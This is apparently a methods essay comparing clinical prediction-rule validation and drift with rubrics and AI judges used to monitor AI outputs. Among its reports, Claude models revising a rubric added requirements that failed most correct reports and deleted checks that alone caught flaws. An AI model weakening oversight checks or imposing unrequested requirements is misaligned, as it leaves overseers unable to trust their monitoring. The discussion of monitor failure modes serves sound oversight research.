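People's opinions of an AI tool are a poor substitute for measuring its effect. Raman and colleagues describe another study, in which a model advised health workers who test patients for diseases such as malaria. The workers reconsidered their decisions and preferred the notes written with the model's help, but they did not get better at testing the patients who needed it.

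### An impact study for an oversight checklist

A person who reviews transcripts with the help of an AI judge is in the same position as a doctor who knows a rule's result. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 transcripts are flawed and reviewers have time to read 585. At present they choose transcripts by user complaints and failed software tests, which gives them 60 flawed ones, and they recognise the flaw in 70% of these, so they catch 42. The judge would give them 90 flawed transcripts, and they would catch 63 at the same rate of recognition. But if they read only the passages that the judge quotes, and therefore recognise just 45% of the flaws, they would catch about 41, which is no improvement even though the judge is just as accurate.

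An impact study would measure the catches directly. The simplest design randomly assigns transcripts to review with or without the judge. However, a reviewer who has learned the rubric will probably apply it to the other transcripts too, much as surgical staff would have carried the checklist between operating rooms. Randomising whole teams of reviewers reduces this problem. Stiell, Grimshaw and colleagues (2007), in *A matched-pair cluster design study protocol to evaluate implementation*, planned such a trial for the Canadian C-spine rule, which helps doctors decide who needs a neck X-ray. In a matched-pair design, researchers pair similar hospitals and randomly choose one from each pair to receive the rule.

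Randomising teams makes a study larger, because the members of a team tend to resemble each other. The required sample grows by the design effect:

**design effect = 1 + (cases per team − 1) × intracluster correlation**

The intracluster correlation is the share of total variation that lies between teams. If reviewers catch 60% of flaws now and the developer hopes for 75%, a trial with independent cases needs about 150 flawed transcripts in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. Sanders and colleagues used a correlation of 0.063 for some of the hospital trials in their review. With that value and 10 flawed transcripts per team, each group needs about 235 flawed transcripts, or 24 teams. With 50 per team, each group needs 13 teams but about 610 flawed transcripts.

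A third group would help explain any benefit. In two of the sore-throat trials, doctors in the control group filled in a structured checklist without the score, so the trials could separate the value of the score from that of examining patients systematically. A developer could likewise give one group of teams nothing new, a second the written criteria, and a third both the criteria and the judge's verdicts. If the second and third groups do equally well, the judge is unnecessary.

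The main results would be the share of flawed outputs that reviewers approve and the share of sound ones that they block. Agreement with the judge would be a bad measure, because reviewers who accept its every decision would score perfectly. The researchers can plant the same flaws in every group's transcripts, provided the people who invent the flaws haven't seen the rubric. They should also use software logs to record whether reviewers opened each transcript and how long they spent on it, since the surgical studies show that a completed form proves little. They should analyze every team in the group it was assigned to, even if it ignored the judge.

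Actual harm to users would be a more convincing outcome than planted flaws, but it is usually too rare to measure reliably. If one output in 10,000 causes a serious incident, a trial would need about 470,000 outputs in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a halving of that rate, even before allowing for the design effect.

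## Drift over time and the revision of rules and rubrics

A checklist that improves decisions today may no longer do so in five years. Patients get older, treatments improve and doctors change whom they treat, while a clinical rule's weights stay the same. Medical researchers call the resulting loss of accuracy drift, and they have worked out how to correct it without rebuilding the rule. Rubrics can go out of date much faster, and a careless revision can do more harm than the drift it was meant to fix.

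### Ten years of heart operations

EuroSCORE predicts a patient's risk of dying in hospital after heart surgery. It dates from 1999 and is based on data from 14,781 patients in eight European countries, according to *Risk Stratification for Postoperative Mortality in Cardiac Surgery*. Hospitals use these predictions to advise patients and to check whether a surgical team has more deaths than expected.

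Van Calster and colleagues describe how the model performed on 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011.

| | Start of the period | End of the period |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who died | 4.1% | 2.8% |
| Average predicted risk | 5.6% | 7.6% |
| Observed-to-expected ratio | 0.73 | 0.37 |

The c-statistic stayed between 0.79 and 0.85 without steadily declining, so the model ranked patients about as well as before. However, its predictions went from a third too high to almost three times too high.

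The predictions rose because the patients were older and more of them had recently had a heart attack. Deaths fell anyway, probably because surgery, anaesthesia and aftercare had improved. Better care may also have made surgeons more willing to operate on high-risk patients, which would have raised the predictions further. By 2011, a hospital with typical patients and a death rate of 5.6%, twice the average, would have seemed to lose a quarter fewer patients than predicted.

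Davis, Lasko and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury*, found the same pattern in a different field. They built several models on patients admitted to American veterans' hospitals in 2003 and tested them on patients admitted up to 2012. The c-statistics stayed near 0.75, but every model, from regressions to neural networks, increasingly overestimated the risk of kidney injury. The share of patients with kidney injury had fallen from 7.7% to 6.2%, even though more patients had diabetes or a history of cancer. A hospital that monitored only the c-statistic would have missed the drift in both examples.

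### When using a rule changes the outcome

Outcomes can also change because doctors act on the predictions. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that predicts septic shock, a dangerous fall in blood pressure caused by infection. Doctors give fluids and steroids to the patients it flags, and many of them never go into shock. The table illustrates this with invented numbers for 1,000 patients.

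| | Doctors don't see the predictions | Doctors treat the high-risk group |
|---|---|---|
| Shock among 200 patients with a predicted risk of 40% | 80 | 20 |
| Shock among 800 patients with a predicted risk of 5% | 40 | 40 |
| Observed-to-expected ratio | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| c-statistic | 0.77 | 0.57 |

Using the model has halved the number of patients who go into shock, but it now looks much worse by both measures. This is a self-defeating prediction. Updating the model on the new patients could undo the benefit, because the new version would give the high-risk group a risk of 10%. Doctors who treat only patients with a risk above 20% would then stop treating this group, and 80 patients would go into shock again.

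A self-fulfilling prediction is more dangerous because it can improve a model's measured performance while harming patients. In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) imagine a hospital that gives radiotherapy to everyone with end-stage cancer. To spare some patients the side effects, it decides to treat only those with the longest predicted survival. Suppose that, with radiotherapy, 60 of 100 patients with slow-growing tumours and 40 of 100 with fast-growing tumours survive for six months. The hospital stops treating the second group, but radiotherapy works better on fast-growing tumours, and without it only 20 of those patients survive. The change leads to 20 more deaths, yet the model's c-statistic rises from 0.60 to 0.71.

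Calibration would show that something had changed, since the model predicted 40 survivors in the untreated group and there were 20. Recalibrating would then lower the prediction to 20%, which seems to confirm that treatment is pointless. Balcarcel and colleagues give a similar example, also hypothetical, in which a hospital denies a machine that oxygenates the blood to anyone with a predicted survival below 10%. The model initially predicts 9% survival for one group of patients, and after several years without the machine, the updated model predicts 0%.

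Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is well calibrated both before and after doctors start using it, then either it changed nobody's treatment or the changes had no effect. The proof covers a simple setting, in which the model uses one yes-or-no feature and doctors had previously treated either everyone or no one. In that setting, a model that prevents harm must become miscalibrated. Accuracy alone therefore can't show whether a model is helping, and the researchers recommend a cluster-randomised trial that compares patient outcomes with and without it.

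Developers who act on a judge's alarms should expect its sensitivity to fall even as the agent improves. Once they fix the kinds of flaw the judge catches, a larger share of the remaining flaws are ones it misses. Sensitivity falls in much the same way when a new model makes subtler mistakes.

The second effect can occur when a monitor stops sessions that it rates as dangerous, because nobody learns how those sessions would have ended. A developer who labels all of these sessions as misconduct and trains the next monitor on those labels will teach it the old monitor's mistakes. Having people judge a random sample of the stopped sessions without seeing the monitor's ratings would reduce this problem.

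### Four sizes of repair

*Dynamic models to predict health outcomes* (Jenkins, Sperrin and colleagues, 2018) sets out the usual ways of updating a regression model. In the table, "old" is the log-odds that the existing model predicts, each *x* is a finding, and researchers estimate *a* and every *b* from new patients. The last column gives the nearest equivalent for a rubric.

| Repair | New log-odds | Problem it can fix | For a rubric |
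|---|---|---|---|
| New intercept | *a* + old | Risks are all too high or too low | Move the pass mark |
| New intercept and slope | *a* + *b* × old | Risks are also too extreme or too timid | Refit the conversion from scores to risks |
| New weights | *a* + *b*₁*x*₁ + … + *b*ₖ*x*ₖ | Some findings predict more or less than they used to | Change the points for each criterion |
| New rule | The same, with different findings | The rule leaves out something important | Rewrite the criteria |

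The first two repairs leave the ranking of patients unchanged, provided *b* is positive, so they suit a model like EuroSCORE, which still ranked patients well. By 2011 its predictions needed an intercept of about −1.05, which multiplies every patient's predicted odds of dying by 0.35 and lowers a predicted risk of 20% to 8%. Researchers replaced the model with EuroSCORE II, published in 2012, which used data from 22,381 patients in 43 countries.

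A new slope scales all of a model's weights by the same factor, so it can't correct a single bad weight. *External validation of models for predicting cumulative live birth* updates a model that predicts success in fertility treatment. In the original model, injecting a sperm into the egg multiplies the odds of a live birth by 1.24, compared with conventional IVF. The new slope shrinks every weight by about a quarter, which lowers this figure to 1.17. Re-estimating the weights lowers it to 0.99, which means the injection makes practically no difference to the odds.

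The larger repairs need much more data. In *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models*, Schnellinger, Yang and Kimmel (2021) took a model that predicts death within a year of a lung transplant, updated it every three months from 2010 to 2015, and tested each version on the next three months' patients. About 60 patients in each quarter's group died. The table shows the calibration slope, which should be 1.

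| Repair every quarter | Numbers to estimate | Using the latest quarter (about 60 deaths) | Using the latest eight quarters (about 480 deaths) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| New intercept | 1 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| New intercept and slope | 2 | 0.77 | 0.92 |
| New weights | 15 | 0.02 | 0.76 |

With only four deaths per estimated parameter, the new weights were almost pure noise, and their overall prediction error was no smaller than the un-updated model's. With 32 deaths per parameter, they did about as well as a new intercept. The team also tried a procedure that uses statistical tests to choose the smallest adequate update. On one quarter's data, it often chose new weights, and its calibration slope was only 0.12.

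If rubrics behave similarly, a developer could reset a pass mark with a modest set of labels, but would need hundreds of flawed outputs to re-estimate the weights of 20 criteria. Binuya, Engelhardt and colleagues (2022), in *Methodological guidance for the evaluation and updating of clinical prediction models*, reviewed 70 guidance papers. The consensus, which fits these results, was that recalibration is often enough when calibration is the main problem, and that new weights are appropriate when the effects of the clinical findings have changed substantially. The reviewers found no warnings about updating a model when high-risk patients receive very effective treatment, as in the septic shock example.

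### Whether local checks should replace external validation

Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023) argue in *All models are local* that hospitals should stop relying on external validation and use "recurring local validation" instead. Each hospital would test a model on its own patients before using it and repeat the test regularly afterwards. The first test can run in silent mode, where the software records its predictions without showing them to doctors, so the predictions can't influence the outcomes they are tested against.

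Their best argument is that a hospital needs to know how the model performs on its own patients, and results from elsewhere can be badly misleading. Many models use information about how a hospital works, such as which tests its doctors order, and there is no reason to expect this to mean the same thing everywhere. The accuracy of EuroSCORE II, for example, has varied widely. *Dynamics in cardiac surgery* (2023) followed it through 103,404 Dutch operations and found observed-to-expected ratios between 0.50 and 0.95 in different quarters, so it overestimated the risk. *External validation of EuroSCORE II, additive EuroSCORE, and the STS predicted risk* found a ratio of 2.50 at a hospital high in the Andes, where the simpler additive version of the original EuroSCORE came closer, at 1.50.

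The same hospital also illustrates the best argument for external validation, which is that a yearly local check at a hospital of this size could miss a doubling of the error. It performed 1,486 operations in just over seven years, and in most years fewer than 25 patients died. In 2025, with nine deaths, the ratio was 2.11, with a confidence interval of 1.10 to 4.05. Pooled studies from many places can detect problems that no single hospital could, and they help a hospital decide which models are worth trying. Independent researchers can also run them, whereas a local check may depend on the vendor's software and staff. The papers that Binuya and colleagues reviewed treat external validity as a prerequisite for using a model in a new setting.

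The dispute is partly about terminology. Testing an unchanged model on a new hospital's patients is external validation by the usual definition, and Youssef and colleagues describe their proposal as a better use of the same idea. They go too far in suggesting that studies at other sites may be unnecessary. Those studies are a reasonable guide to how well a model ranks patients, which tends to hold up better than calibration. Each site still has to check its own calibration, and a small site should make only small adjustments to the model, for the reason Schnellinger and colleagues found.

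### When people and models revise a rubric

A rubric can drift even if the outputs stay the same, because people change their minds about what they want. In 2024, Shreya Shankar and colleagues reported that users of EvalGen, a tool for building automated checks, changed their criteria as they graded. The researchers called this criteria drift. People often learn what matters to them by seeing real outputs, so some of this revision is an improvement. But the first and last labels in a batch may then follow different standards. Having graders regrade their first 20 or so outputs at the end would show how far their standards have moved.

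Many teams instead ask a language model to review the rubric for gaps and ambiguities, often several times in a row. Asgari and colleagues tested this on their security reports by having a model revise the rubric four times without seeing any labels. When it started from the handwritten checks, the share of correct reports that passed fell from 97% to 6% in one run with Claude Opus and 11% in another, and to 64% with Claude Sonnet. Most of the added checks were for advice on how to fix each problem, which the task did not require.

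When the reviser started from the rubric learned from human labels, it made the opposite error. That rubric included an open-ended question about whether the report mentioned every other real weakness. Opus deleted the question as "vague" in nearly every environment, and the share of unplanned omissions that the rubric caught fell from 100% to 25% in one run and 8% in the other. Sonnet replaced the question with a closed list of the omissions it expected. Across all the runs, the revisers deleted 186 checks. Of these, 78 had each been the only check to catch some flawed report, and only two had ever helped to fail a correct report.

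The model's own test cases did not reveal the problem, because the model had written its "good" reports to the same mistaken standard as its checks. In one experiment, a judge's verdicts matched the verdicts the model intended on at least 71 of 72 test reports, but the rubric still failed 94% of the correct reports.

Asgari and colleagues propose treating each revision like a change to software, which has to pass tests before anyone uses it. Their most reliable gate compares the old and new rubrics check by check, using human pass-or-fail labels and the judge's stored answers:

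- It blocks the deletion or rewriting of any check that a person wrote or that came from human labels.
- It blocks the deletion of any other check that is the only one to catch some flawed output.
- It blocks a new check that fails even one correct output.
- It blocks a rewritten check that fails more correct outputs than before or loses a catch that no other check makes.

With this gate, nine of ten drifting revision series stayed within 5 points of their starting quality on held-out environments. In the tenth, Sonnet rewrote a protected check so thoroughly that the software treated it as a new one, and the share of correct reports that passed fell from 75% to 58%.

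Simpler gates were less dependable. One accepted a revision if results on four labelled environments stayed about the same, so it accepted a revision that changed nothing there but reduced the share of correct reports that passed elsewhere from 96% to 71%. The better gate recovered only about half of the loss on the SummEdits summaries, and all the revisers were Claude models.

The gate also preserves the faults of the original rubric. After four rounds of gated revision, the handwritten checks still caught none of the unplanned omissions. Some human-written checks will eventually be wrong, so if all of them are protected, people need a way to remove them when new labels or a new policy justify it. For routine maintenance, the safest instruction in these experiments let the model delete or merge checks but never add requirements. Even that instruction lowered the share of consistent SummEdits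 summaries that passed from 78% to 71%.

### When to validate again

EuroSCORE's observed-to-expected ratio took ten years to halve, but an AI developer that releases a new model can, in one day, replace every output that a rubric grades. Anthropic, for example, published system cards for Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 and Mythos 5.2 in November. A supplier's update can replace the judge model just as suddenly. Davis and colleagues recommended that hospitals respond to periods of rapid drift instead of updating only once or twice a year, and a yearly schedule is even less suitable for a rubric.

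Sudden changes are easier to check for than gradual ones because the developer usually knows about them beforehand. No one can identify the day when British heart patients became too different for EuroSCORE to remain accurate, but a developer can test a rubric on a new model's outputs before the model is released. The following events should each trigger a check.

| Event | What may have changed | What to check |
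|---|---|---|
| A new version of the graded model | How common and how subtle the flaws are, and the judge's error rates | Human labels for a random sample of the new outputs |
| A new judge, judge prompt or setting | How the judge reads each item | Old and new judges on the same labelled outputs |
| An edited rubric | The standard itself | Sensitivity and specificity on labelled outputs, before and after |
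| New users, languages, tasks or tools | The kinds of case | A local validation, first in silent mode |
| Training on the rubric or a similar one | The link between score and quality | An independent measure that training did not use |
| A new policy or medical guideline | What counts as a good output | The old labels, which may now be wrong |
| A new use for the verdicts, such as blocking instead of review | The cost of each kind of error | The threshold and the effect on decisions |

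Testing a new judge takes the least work of these checks because it needs no new human labels. Several changes often happen at once, as when a developer releases a new model and adopts it as the judge on the same day. Grading some old outputs with the new judge and some new outputs with the old judge helps separate the effect of changing the judge from the effect of changing the model being judged.

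Some changes come without warning, so the developer also needs automatic monitoring. *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival* describes one such system for COVID-19 patients in New York. After every 500 patients, the software checked calibration in the latest 2,000 and updated the model if the error exceeded a set limit. Hospitals learn within weeks whether a patient survived, but nobody may ever find out whether an AI output was flawed. A developer can instead track the share of outputs that the judge flags. If the judge normally flags 5.9% of 10,000 outputs a week, chance alone will rarely move that figure by more than 0.7 percentage points. A larger change is a reason to have people label a sample. A steady figure does little to rule out drift, because flaws can become rarer while false alarms become more common.

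Regulators of medical AI have a similar arrangement for planned changes. A manufacturer can include a "predetermined change control plan" in its original application to the US Food and Drug Administration, describing which updates it expects to make and how it will monitor the product. It can then make those updates without seeking approval each time. Van Amsterdam and colleagues object that the monitoring in these plans centres on predictive accuracy, which can look good even when a self-fulfilling prediction harms patients.

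A developer could write such a plan for a rubric. The plan might let staff move the pass mark within stated limits or remove duplicate criteria after a routine test, but require full validation for any new requirement. It would have to cover more than a medical plan does, because much of the change comes from the graded model and from a judge that another company may control. Someone outside the team would also need to enforce it, because a developer that supervises itself can rewrite the plan whenever a rubric fails, while a manufacturer needs the regulator's consent to relax its plan.

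### When to retire a rubric

The medical literature contains little guidance on when to abandon a rule. Binuya and colleagues found no methods even for removing single predictors that had lost their value. Some signs that a rubric should be abandoned follow from how rubrics work, though nobody seems to have tested them.

The most visible sign that a rubric has become too easy is that scores bunch at the top. Suppose a judge catches 90% of flawed outputs and wrongly fails 2% of sound ones. A perfect model would then pass 98% of the time, and a model with flaws in 1.1% of its outputs would pass 97% of the time. Two-thirds of the second model's failures would be the judge's mistakes, so the rubric could hardly distinguish it from a perfect model. Scores can also bunch because the judge gives nearly everything the same score, as the new Mistral judge did with 93% of research proposals. Grading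 some outputs from an old, weak model helps show which explanation is right. If they score much lower, the judge still works and the rubric has become too easy.

A rubric also needs replacing if most of the serious problems that users and reviewers report match none of its criteria, or if its Youden's J on the latest model's outputs is close to zero. Moving the pass mark won't help, because the scores no longer separate good outputs from bad ones. The developer needs to write new criteria after looking at recent failures, and then validate the new rubric. The developer can keep running the old one as a low-effort alarm, since a sudden drop in a score that has stayed near the maximum for months probably means that something has broken.
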